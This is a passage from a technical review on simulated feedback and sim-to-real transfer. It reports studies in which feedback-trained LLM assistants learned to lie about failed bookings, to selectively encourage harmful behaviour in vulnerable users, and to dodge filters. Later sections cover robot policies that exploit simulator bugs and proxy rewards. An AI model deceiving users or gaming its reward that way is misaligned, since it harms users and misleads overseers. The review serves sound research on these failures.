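Training an assistant only on users' ratings can reward it for hiding its failures. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the assistant with KTO, which learns from individual replies marked good or bad, without needing paired comparisons. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

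In one experiment, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the problem. After a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should travel at all, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

In another experiment, some simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and rewarded the assistant for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

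The obvious precautions did not work reliably. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training.

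The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour and did not test the assistants on real people, so the experiments show how training on such feedback affects an assistant, but not how common such feedback is. The researchers argue that a small minority of such users would be enough, and the 2% result supports this. The cause also differs from the one in Suh and colleagues' study. A simulated user who rewards a comforting lie may be quite realistic, so a more faithful simulator would not solve the problem.

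Later experiments have found less dramatic forms of exploitation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two assistants trained with the same simulated user at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much the user's messages vary. The assistant with the more predictable user learned habits that suited that user, so it earned higher rewards in training but did worse on τ²-bench, another customer-service test. τ²-bench also uses a simulated user, so the result measures transfer to a different simulator, not to real people.

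Simulators that also rate the assistant, like the ones Naous and colleagues trained, could be open to the kind of manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, because the assistant talks directly to the model that rates it. A separate judge that knows the user's goal may be harder to mislead, but it can have its own biases. Naous and colleagues also cite Abdulhai and others (2025), who used a separate judge's scores after each turn to try to make an assistant less deceptive.

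### Showing the evaluator what happened next

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to remove one reason for lying. Its main example is a shopping assistant. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and the assistant can see product features that the customer can't. The customer asks questions, then buys one of three products or none.

A customer who rates the conversation immediately can give a high rating to an assistant that made a false promise. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after the decision, such as the customer finding out that the television isn't 8K. The evaluator compares two conversations and chooses the better one only after this simulation. The researchers used a language model as both customer and evaluator, collected 11,000 preference pairs for each type of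 task, and trained assistants with DPO and with reinforcement learning.

They argue that the simulated outcome can help even if it is sometimes wrong. An evaluator who has to guess the outcome may believe the assistant, so the assistant can raise its score by making the evaluator's guess more optimistic. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't see the conversation, so the assistant can't persuade it.

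This argument applies to persuasion but not to every consistent error. If the simulated outcomes always left out the repair costs of cheap televisions, the assistant could still learn to recommend them too often. In the experiment, a table of product features determined whether a purchase met the requirement, so few such errors were possible. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events may need a different kind of simulation.

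They then tested two DPO-trained assistants with 200 people. Both had learned from simulated preference pairs, but only one had learned from an evaluator that had seen a simulated outcome. In the table, true utility is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

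| | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcome shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. People liked the two assistants equally well until they found out what they had bought, so ordinary satisfaction ratings would not have shown the difference.

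This is direct evidence that a change in simulated labels can benefit real people. But the setting was narrow. Participants chose from a few fixed questions, read replies the assistants had generated in advance, and shopped for an assigned requirement rather than for themselves. The study also had no untrained assistant for comparison, so it shows that one kind of simulated label was better than another, but not how much either improved on the starting point.

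### A simulated user that helped real writers

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also used simulated futures to label replies, and they compared the result with an untrained assistant. They wanted an assistant that asks useful questions instead of guessing what the user wants. For each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The conversation then gets the score

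R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S measures success at the task, such as how closely a document resembles the article the user had in mind. The middle term penalises long conversations, with λ setting the size of the penalty, and J is a judge model's score for how well the assistant engages the user. A reply's score is the average of R over several simulated continuations. Replies with higher and lower scores form the preference pairs for DPO, so the preference labels come from the simulator.

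In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code straight away but makes unwanted choices, such as removing common words. Another asks about these choices first. A judge that sees only the replies prefers the one with code because it looks more complete. If the judge also sees two or three simulated turns, it prefers the question because that leads to a correct program.

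In a test with 201 people, each participant wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Participants were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and took 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time with the trained model than with the one instructed to ask questions. Some participants found the instructed model repetitive, and one user of the trained model similarly complained of having to repeat information.

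This success is surprising given Suh and colleagues' result, because they took their role-play instructions and much of their study design from *CollabLLM*. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues rewarded success at a known task and penalised length, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on judge models alone. Wu and colleagues also included document writing in both training and testing, while Suh and colleagues trained on general conversations and tested on writing. The two studies also used different underlying models. Wu and colleagues did not try a fine-tuned simulator, which might have produced an even better assistant.

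How people compared the assistants may also matter. Participants in Suh and colleagues' study chose between two replies at every turn, so they could reject a clarifying question in favor of a finished draft before seeing whether the question helped. In the *CollabLLM* study, people worked with a single assistant for at least eight turns before giving their final ratings. By then, their answers to its questions could have improved the document.

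## How researchers test whether a policy transfers

The most direct test of a policy is to try it on real people or real robots, but few projects have the resources to do that for every policy they train. Researchers therefore also use tests that need fewer resources, listed here roughly in order of how much they can rule out. One is to run the policy in a held-out simulator, which is a simulator that played no part in training.

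| Test | What it can rule out | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes in the same simulator | The policy only works in its training scenes | Computing time | Every error in the physics or the scoring rule |
| A different physics engine or other held-out simulator | The gain depends on a quirk of one simulator | Rebuilding the task | Errors that both simulators share |
| Recorded real data | The policy can't interpret real images or acts very differently from a demonstrator | Collecting the recordings | The consequences of the policy's own actions |
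| Paired trials in simulation and reality | The gain is absent in the real scenes tested | Robot time and supervision | Rare failures and scenes that nobody tried |

Testing a policy on new scenes helps detect overfitting. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated and 18 real robot tasks, publishes its scene layouts so that teams can reproduce the results. It also tests submitted policies on hidden layouts, which should expose a policy tuned to the published ones. But a policy that exploits a physics bug can still pass, because the hidden layouts run on the same physics.

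### A gain that disappeared in another engine

In *PhySA* (2026), Fu, He and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk less jerkily. They used reinforcement learning, so this is evidence about simulator rewards rather than preference pairs. One part of the reward penalised effort in fast-moving joints, and a program adjusted the penalties during training. Another part was a language model's rating of short clips, but clips with jerkier movement turned out to get higher ratings.

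In the physics engine MuJoCo, the policy's average joint acceleration was 59.5% lower than that of a rival method. The researchers then repeated the comparison with the same task and body in IsaacLab, a simulator that runs on PhysX, and the difference was only 2.2%, well within the noise. When they gave the smoothness term 50 to 60 times more weight to match its size in MuJoCo, the difference was still only about 1%.

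Fu and colleagues suspect that the advantage disappeared in IsaacLab because the two engines divide up time differently. A foot hitting the floor causes a brief spike in force, which MuJoCo normally smooths out by computing several short steps for each decision the policy makes. When they retrained in MuJoCo with steps of a sixtieth of a second, joint acceleration was nearly five times higher, so the measured smoothness of a gait depends partly on the simulator's settings. This doesn't prove that the time step removed the advantage. The researchers suggest running IsaacLab with MuJoCo's time step to test that, but they have not done it.

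A simpler explanation is that the original gain may have been mostly luck, leaving little to transfer. The 59.5% came from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the comparison with three random seeds, the difference was 7.2% and not statistically significant.

A simulated test on another humanoid, the Unitree G1, failed partly because of a mistake in the setup. The reward included a bonus for keeping the torso above 1.1 metres, but the G1's standing height is only 0.793 metres, so it never earned the bonus. Correcting the threshold and trying 38 settings still produced no significant improvement overall. The test changed both the robot and the simulator, so it's unclear which caused the failure. Failure in a new simulator is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting the original one.

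### Why passing is not proof

A second simulator is most informative when its errors are unrelated to those of the first, which is hard to arrange. Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for predicting how policies will do on two common real robots, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). They built it on the simulator SAPIEN, then repeated some of the tests in Isaac Sim and again found good agreement with the real robots. But both simulators use the physics engine PhysX, as Zhou and colleagues point out in their audit of contact errors. A policy that benefits from an error in PhysX could therefore pass in both.

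Engines from different developers can also leave out the same effect, such as the bounce of a dropped can. Simulated users have the same problem. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with several simulated users but kept the same judges. The role-play assistant showed a gain with every simulated user, but not in the test with people.

A held-out simulator also becomes less useful each time researchers use it to make a choice. If a team trains fifty policies and keeps the one that scores highest in the held-out simulator, that score will probably overstate how good the policy is, because picking the top scorer in any simulator tends to favor policies whose scores there are too high.

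### What recorded data can predict

Recordings contain real camera images and real movements, so they avoid the simulator's errors. The usual test gives the policy a recorded image and measures how far its action is from the demonstrator's. This takes few resources but predicts real performance poorly. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.31 between this measure and real success for six policies on three tasks, compared with 0.92 for SIMPLER. *AutoEval* (2025) also found that action error matched the results of human-run trials less closely than its own method, which automates trials on a real robot arm.

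One likely reason is that an action's distance from a demonstration poorly predicts its consequences, as with RoboMonkey's labels. The policy also never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes in this test. After a slightly wrong movement, a real robot may see something that isn't in any recording.

Recordings are more useful for testing the simulator itself. Li and colleagues replayed recorded robot commands in simulation and adjusted the simulated arm's controller until the arm followed nearly the same path as the real one. The simulator's errors in ranking policies were two to three times larger with less accurate controller settings.

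### Measuring agreement between simulation and reality

In paired trials, researchers run the same policy in simulation and in reality, ideally in matching scenes. If they test N policies, and policy i scores S_i in simulation and R_i in reality, its transfer gap is S_i − R_i. Three other measures describe how well the simulator predicts differences between policies.

The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores are to a straight line:

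r = Σ (S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √(Σ (S_i − S̄)² × Σ (R_i − R̄)²)

S̄ and R̄ are the average scores, and each sum runs over all N policies. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. The correlation can't replace the transfer gap, because adding the same error to every policy's score doesn't change the correlation.

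Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. If there are no ties and d_i is the difference between policy i's two ranks, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d_i² / (N × (N² − 1))

Ranks ignore the size of a mistake. Swapping two policies that really succeed 60% and 61% of the time counts as much as swapping neighbours at 20% and 80%. The smaller swap may be nothing but noise in the real trials, while the larger one would make the simulator useless for choosing between those policies. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

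MMRV = (1/N) × Σ_i max_j (|R_i − R_j| × v_ij)

Here v_ij is 1 if simulation and reality put policies i and j in a different order, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real score between it and any policy it is misordered with, then averages these differences over all policies. An MMRV of 0.05 means a policy's worst misordering involves a real difference of 5 percentage points on average. Lower is better, and 0 means every pair is in the right order.

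All these measures depend on which results go into them. *H2RBench* (2026) computes its correlations over 16 combinations of a method and a task. Pooling tasks gives more data points, but it can overstate how well a simulator compares methods. Suppose method A scores 0.90 in simulation and 0.80 in reality on an easy task, while method B scores 0.80 and 0.90. On a hard task, A scores 0.20 and 0.10, and B scores 0.10 and 0.20. The simulator ranks the methods in the wrong order on both tasks, yet the correlation over all four points is 0.96, because both methods score much higher on the easy task in simulation and in reality. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV within each task, which would be 0.10 in this example.

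### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues used paired trials to test Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. They used reinforcement learning in Habitat to train nine policies, with different sensors and simulator settings, to reach a given point in an unfamiliar room. They then filled a real room with cardboard obstacles, scanned it in 3D, and ran each policy on the same routes in the room and in the scanned copy.

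The researchers did 405 real runs, using three arrangements of obstacles, five routes in each and three attempts per route. Each run took about six minutes, and a person watched for all 40.5 hours. The simulated runs took less than a minute.

With the settings from a 2019 navigation competition, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. A score that also rewards short routes had a correlation of 0.60, but it still put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

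Part of the problem was how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. The simulator then measured the straight line from the start to the end of that movement, even if the line passed through an obstacle. Policies learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot's bump sensors made it stop when it hit something.

Kadian and colleagues then tried different simulator settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulated and real results agreed best with sliding off and no random error. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the route score, and the number of misordered pairs fell from nine to five.

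These improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the settings and measured the correlation on the same nine policies and the same real runs. Testing on new policies would have been fairer. Removing all random error worked best, which is odd because real robots don't move perfectly. The researchers suggest that their model of this error was wrong.

Exploiting the simulator did not always make a policy bad. The three policies trained with sliding ranked third, fourth and sixth of nine by route score on the real robot. But their simulated scores in the scanned copy of the room were too high by 0.06 to 0.22, so anyone choosing a policy by those scores could easily have passed over a better one.

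### SIMPLER and its successors

SIMPLER tests policies for robot arms that pick up, move and store objects. The policies were trained on real images, so Li and colleagues made the simulated images more realistic by using photographs of the real scene as the background and matching the colours of the robot and the objects. The comparison took about 1,500 trials. For six policies on one of the robots, the average correlation was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056.

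The simulator also predicted some specific weaknesses. Patterned table surfaces lowered success by 24% on average in simulation and 25% in reality, while new plain colours had little effect in either. One policy, Octo-Base, was unusually sensitive to the colour of the simulated arm. The researchers checked this by covering the real arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than another policy.

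*AutoEval* found that simulated trials agreed less closely with human-run trials than its automated real-world trials did. For the simulated trials, it used one of SIMPLER's scenes and built another in the same way. It couldn't simulate a cloth-handling task because SIMPLER's simulator did not support soft objects. SIMPLER's photographic backgrounds also require a fixed camera, but many newer policies use a camera attached to the robot's wrist.

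*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by turning a short video of a real scene into a 3D model that looks realistic from any angle. Building a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. The researchers compared simulated and real performance in six scenes, with 20 real trials per policy in each. The average correlation was 0.9, and the lowest was 0.81. By contrast, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on the simulated LIBERO tasks, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

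The comparison covered only four types of policy. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, four policies would still produce a correlation above 0.9 in 5% of cases. Similar results in six scenes make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how well the simulator would predict real scores for other types of policy.

PolaRiS also depends on brief extra training with about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, which adapts the policies to the simulator's images. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably, but too much training also lowered it. The policy tested in the simulator is therefore a slightly altered version of the one on the real robot. Jain and colleagues recommend PolaRiS for quick estimates during development but not as a full replacement for real trials.

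Results for the *RoboDojo* benchmark are less encouraging. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine robot models ranked on the benchmark's simulated tasks with how they ranked on its real ones. The rank correlation was 0.58 for success rates and 0.18 for progress through a task, which another model estimated from video.

These figures don't measure transfer directly, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose real tasks that do not match the simulated ones, and the benchmark provides separate training data for each. The success rates were also so low that the ranking is unstable. On the real robots, the second-place model succeeded in 4.7% of trials and the seventh-place model in 1.8%, a difference of about five successes.

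Liu and colleagues also looked at six tasks with comparable goals in simulation and on real robots. Models generally made less progress on the real robots, and much less when inserting tubes or hanging mugs. On average, they did slightly better in reality at filling a pen holder. This would be expected if contact is the hardest thing to simulate, since inserting a tube leaves much less room for error than filling a pen holder.

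### A simulator can pass with ordinary policies and fail with an optimised one

The policies in the SIMPLER and PolaRiS studies had learned mainly from recordings of real robots. Apart from the short adjustment in PolaRiS, nobody had trained them to score well in the test simulator. Training on simulator labels, by contrast, pushes a policy toward whatever behavior the simulator rewards.

Suppose researchers validate a simulator with four ordinary policies, A to D, and then use its labels to train a fifth, E:

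| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| E, trained on the simulator's labels | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

For each of the first four policies, the real success rate is 80% of the simulated rate. The Pearson and rank correlations for these four are both 1, and the MMRV is 0. E's real success rate is 0.40, the same as A's. If E had followed the same pattern as the other four, its rate would have been 0.76, the best of the five. With E included, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.15, the rank correlation falls to 0.21, and the MMRV rises to 0.144.

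The original validation was correct for policies like A to D, but it did not test E's behaviour because none of those policies behaved that way. Validating a simulator on ordinary policies therefore does not validate it for a policy optimised against it.

Adding E to a large validation set may not make the problem obvious either. With five copies each of A to D, the correlation including E would be 0.69, which many researchers would consider acceptable. But the correlation gives E the same weight as any other policy, even though E has the highest simulated score and is therefore the one they would choose.

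A better check includes policies from several stages of training on the simulator's labels. If their simulated scores keep rising while their real scores level off or fall, the optimisation has gone too far. Kadian and colleagues found wall-sliding partly because their policies had been trained in the simulator they were testing. PhysMoDPO's real-robot study likewise used the generator trained on the simulator's labels.

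### How many real trials are enough

Success rates measured in real trials also have sampling error. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its measured success rate over n independent trials is √(p × (1 − p) / n). At 80% success and 20 trials, this is 8.9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 17 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 246 trials.

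Comparing two policies is harder than measuring one because both results are uncertain. If one policy's true success rate is 80% and the other's is 70%, the worse policy will come out ahead in about 18% of tests that give each policy 20 trials, and some other tests will end in a tie. A simulator could therefore rank the two policies correctly and still appear wrong.

This noise also lowers correlations. Suppose a simulator predicts every policy's true success rate perfectly, but each real measurement has a standard error of 9 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation will be about 0.74. If their standard deviation is 30 points, it will be about 0.96. A high correlation is therefore easier to get when the policies differ widely in quality. Li and colleagues included a policy from the very start of its training, which almost any simulator should rank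 near the bottom. The differences that preference training produces are often much smaller.

Researchers can compare two policies more precisely, without running more trials, by testing both in the same scenes. Suppose two policies each attempt 100 scenes. Both succeed in 65, only the first succeeds in 15, only the second succeeds in 5, and both fail in 15. The first policy leads by 80% to 70%. If each policy had been tested in a separate set of scenes, the margin of error on this 10-point lead would be about 12 points. Because the scenes are the same, it is only about 8.5 points, and the lead is statistically significant.

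RoboArena compares pairs of policies on real robots in many laboratories. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, describes it as a distributed system built on a shared robot platform, DROID. An evaluator chooses a task, runs two policies from the same starting scene, and says which did better without knowing which is which. Evaluators who knew might judge a familiar or favourite policy more kindly. The Bradley-Terry model can combine these comparisons into an overall ranking, just as it turns preference labels into scores.

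Researchers now check simulators against RoboArena's results. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between PolaRiS and RoboArena's average progress scores, and *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between its own simulated benchmark and 752 RoboArena trials of picking up objects. A pairwise ranking doesn't show how often a policy succeeds, because the better of two policies may still fail most of the time.

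SureSim, a method from 2025, estimates a policy's actual success rate by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones. It uses a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. Researchers draw scenes at random, run the policy in simulation in all of them, and repeat a small number of the trials on the real robot. In its basic form, the estimate is

estimated real success = average simulated success + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired scenes

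The last term corrects for the simulator's average error. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The researchers test it in another 40 scenes both in simulation, where it succeeds 36 times, and in reality, where it succeeds 28 times. The correction is −20 percentage points, so the estimated real-world success rate is 70%.

The 40 real trials alone would also give 70%, so the benefit of adding simulated trials is a smaller margin of error. How much smaller depends on how well the simulator predicts which scenes will go wrong. If every real success also succeeds in simulation, the usual approximation gives a margin of 12.5 points, compared with 14.2 for the real trials alone. The 40 paired trials then give about the same precision as 51 real trials without simulation. But if one of the 28 real successes fails in simulation, while the totals stay the same, the advantage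 disappears. SureSim itself uses confidence intervals designed to remain valid with few trials.

This method can correct even a large simulator error, as long as the real scenes are a random sample of those the researchers care about and the real trials use the policy being evaluated. In the five-policy example, a correction measured on policy D would lower E's simulated score from 0.95 to 0.79, which is still nearly twice E's real success rate. Each time researchers train a policy further on the simulator's labels, they need new real trials to measure the simulator's error for that policy.

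## Ways to make policies less dependent on the simulator

When researchers know what is wrong with a simulator, they can repair it, as with the threshold in PhysX, or fine-tune a simulated user on real messages. Other remedies target errors that nobody has found yet or that would take too much work to fix. Most of the evidence for them comes from reinforcement learning on simulator rewards rather than preference pairs.

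### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation means training a policy on many random versions of a simulator, as Muratore and colleagues did. Researchers choose a range for each quantity they are unsure about. *SwingBot* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to swing by its arms, multiplies the mass of the robot's base by 0.85 to 1.15, varies its surface friction from 0.6 to 1.0, and delays its commands by up to five time steps. For policies that use cameras, researchers also vary lighting, backgrounds and camera positions.

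In the can example, careful placement succeeds 90% of the time and the fast drop 95%, because the simulated can hardly bounces. Suppose the researchers add two versions with bouncier cans, in which the drop succeeds 70% and 40% of the time and careful placement still succeeds 90%. The drop's average success rate falls to 68%. If each label comes from a randomly chosen version, the drop wins 19% of the untied comparisons, down from 68% with the original version alone. The labels no longer favor a trick that depends on one particular setting. But errors shared by all the versions remain, so this works only if the researchers think to vary the bounce.

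Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, tested the method on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They trained two walking policies in simulation, varying the robot's masses, lengths and centre of mass for both. They also sampled the friction between foot and ground from 0.6 to 1.0 for one policy, but fixed it at 1.0 for the other. On carpet, the real robot walked about equally well with either policy. On a wet vinyl sheet, it fell in 3 of 10 trials with the policy trained on fixed friction and in none of 10 with the policy trained on varied friction. This is weak evidence, because if the policies were equally good, all three falls would still occur with the same policy about a fifth of the time.

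The difference was clearer on a slope in an indoor copy of the moon's surface. A policy trained without any randomisation walked well on the flat part but fell in 9 of 10 trials when crossing the slope. A policy that had practised on simulated slopes of up to 20 degrees either got across or stopped halfway and stood still. Naik and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to stop because the reward penalised falls. Varying the ground can't correct that, because the reward function was the same on every slope.

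Performance in simulation may not show whether a policy needs to be trained with randomisation. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived about as well in simulation as the other policies. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without it made the bicycle shake so strongly that it fell immediately.

*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) gives a real example of an error that all the versions share. OmniReset, an earlier method for training robot arms, varied the masses of objects but fixed the friction coefficient of the gripper's pads at 100. Anything the gripper pressed on stuck between the pads, so physically implausible grasps worked with every mass. The researchers wanted realistic friction, but policies trained from scratch with low friction didn't learn at all in their first experiments. They settled on a coefficient of 2.

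Wider ranges cover more errors, but they also make policies cautious. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid missed its commanded forward speed by 0.35 metres per second after training with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. *AffordSim* (2026) found a similar limit when a real arm had to put a banana on a plate. The best policy succeeded in 1 of 10 trials with fixed object positions in its simulated training data, 5 of 10 when the positions varied within 20 centimetres, and 4 of 10 when they varied within 30. The wider ranges also came with more training data, so the gain up to 20 centimetres may not be due to variety alone.

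### Restricting what the policy can do

Another approach is to restrict the policy to actions the simulator models well. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, did this with a soft robotic fish that swims by bending its tail with a single motor. Simulating the water accurately would have been too slow for reinforcement learning, so they used a simple model that has no wake and in which the force on the tail depends only on the tail's speed at that moment.

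In this model, thrust grows with the square of the tail's speed, and that speed is proportional to stroke size times frequency. A 20-degree stroke once a second therefore produces the same thrust as a 2-degree stroke ten times a second. A policy that controlled the motor directly learned the small, fast flutter. The researchers had fitted the model to recordings of slower swimming, in which 92% of the power in the tail's speed was at frequencies below 4 cycles per second, so they could not know whether the flutter would work in real water.

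Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy could make the stroke smaller and faster. Smoothing the commands worked fairly well when the fish swam forwards, with 93% of the power below 4 hertz, but the share fell to 68% when it swam backwards. Maloney and colleagues instead had the policy set six numbers that define a rhythmic motion: its frequency, its centre, and four that determine the size and shape of the stroke. A fixed limit on the frequency made the flutter impossible. In simulation, this policy kept 97% of the power below 4 hertz, compared with 44% for the policy that controlled the motor directly.

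The researchers ran the restricted policy on the real fish in an outdoor pool, without further training. The fish came within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 ordinary trials and in 5 of 8 trials where someone disturbed the fish or the water. The researchers placed the targets by hand, so these counts don't give a general success rate.

The result shows that a policy trained in a very crude simulator can work on hardware, but not that the restriction was the reason. Maloney and colleagues acknowledge that they never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish. Their comparison in simulation wasn't controlled either, because they trained the policies with different versions of the water and motor models. They also used domain randomisation, varying the water model's coefficients by up to 20%, which may have helped.

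The researchers mistakenly set the real fish's frequency ceiling to 6 hertz instead of the 4 used in training, and only 62% of the measured power was below 4 hertz. The fish therefore spent some of its time outside the range where the model had been checked, but it still often reached its target.

Restricting the motion also reduces agility. The fish missed all four targets that lay to the side and slightly behind it, because it couldn't turn tightly enough in the pool. A policy with direct control of the tail might have managed those turns if the simulator had been good enough for it to learn them.

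### Staying near familiar states

The fish researchers knew which motions their model covered. When nobody knows this, the reference policy's behaviour can serve as a rough guide. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy objective because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. A policy trained only to raise average speed learned to have self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

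Human drivers hardly ever block a ramp, so the link between speed and journey time had never been tested in that situation. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for reaching states that the reference policy rarely reaches. The usual penalty, which β controls in DPO, instead compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state the new policy reaches.

The two penalties can give very different results over a long task. Suppose the reference policy steps left or right with equal probability, and a new policy steps right 55% of the time. Their action probabilities are close in every state. But after 1,000 steps, the new policy is on average 100 steps to the right of its start, and the reference policy gets that far right in fewer than one run in a thousand. Something similar happened in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy objective rewarded saving money on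 insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

average proxy reward − λ × √χ²(μ, μ₀)

μ is the distribution of states and actions that the new policy visits, and μ₀ is the same distribution for the reference policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of μ/μ₀ over everything the new policy visits, minus 1. It penalizes behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more than the KL divergence does. If a policy always does something the reference policy does 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence is 6.9, while the χ² divergence is 999 and its square root is about 32.

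The theory sets λ to σ × √(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, so a perfect proxy (r = 1) needs no penalty. With this λ, any policy that scores higher than the reference policy on the whole expression must also have a higher true reward, as long as it visits only what the reference policy also visits.

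The table shows the true reward in three simulators, and higher is better. Both penalties use the χ² divergence, so they differ only in what they compare. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
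| Penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, the penalty on action probabilities prevented the disaster but did not improve on the reference policy. The penalty on visited states achieved most of the possible gain. In the pandemic task, that same penalty achieved little gain, perhaps because the best policies there behave very differently from the reference policy, and the penalty discourages such differences.

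These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. Someone who knew the true reward could train on it directly and wouldn't need the penalty. The method also needs a second network to estimate the penalty by learning to tell the two policies' states apart. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the original version trained this network too little, so the policy still visited states that the reference policy rarely reached. Training the network for longer reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues also train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, but this correlation is still a guess.

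For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are the same, because the reply doesn't affect which question it gets. They differ for robots, cars and longer conversations. None of these experiments used hardware, and the method addresses errors in the scoring rule rather than in the physics. Because the penalty compares states that the policies visit in the simulator, a policy could stay in familiar states there but leave them on a real robot if the simulated physics is wrong.

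### Adding human judgments and real data

People can correct a reward model without labelling all of its training data themselves. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, first trained a reward model on artificial comparisons from ten earlier robot tasks, labelled using each task's built-in reward. They looked for starting weights that a few training steps could adapt to any of those tasks. On new tasks in simulation, again with artificial labels, the model usually did as well as an earlier method, PEBBLE, with a twentieth as many new comparisons.

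This made it practical to ask people, who gave around a hundred answers or fewer per task. The program selected the pairs with the least certain predictions, but the two options often looked identical to people, so the researchers let them skip questions. Pretraining on the older tasks could also make a new task harder to learn. PEBBLE made good progress at closing a door, probably by slamming the arm into it, while the pretrained model favoured grasping the handle first, which was unnecessary and harder to learn.

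The people in these tests judged simulated movements, so their answers could correct the scoring rule but not the simulator's physics. Hejna and Sadigh also ran policies on a real Franka Panda arm, but they had trained those policies in simulation, with reward models pretrained on artificial comparisons. When reaching for two target positions, the arm ended up about 6 centimetres away on average, compared with 10 and 13 centimetres for PEBBLE. This is evidence that the policies worked on hardware, but it doesn't show that human labels closed the transfer gap.

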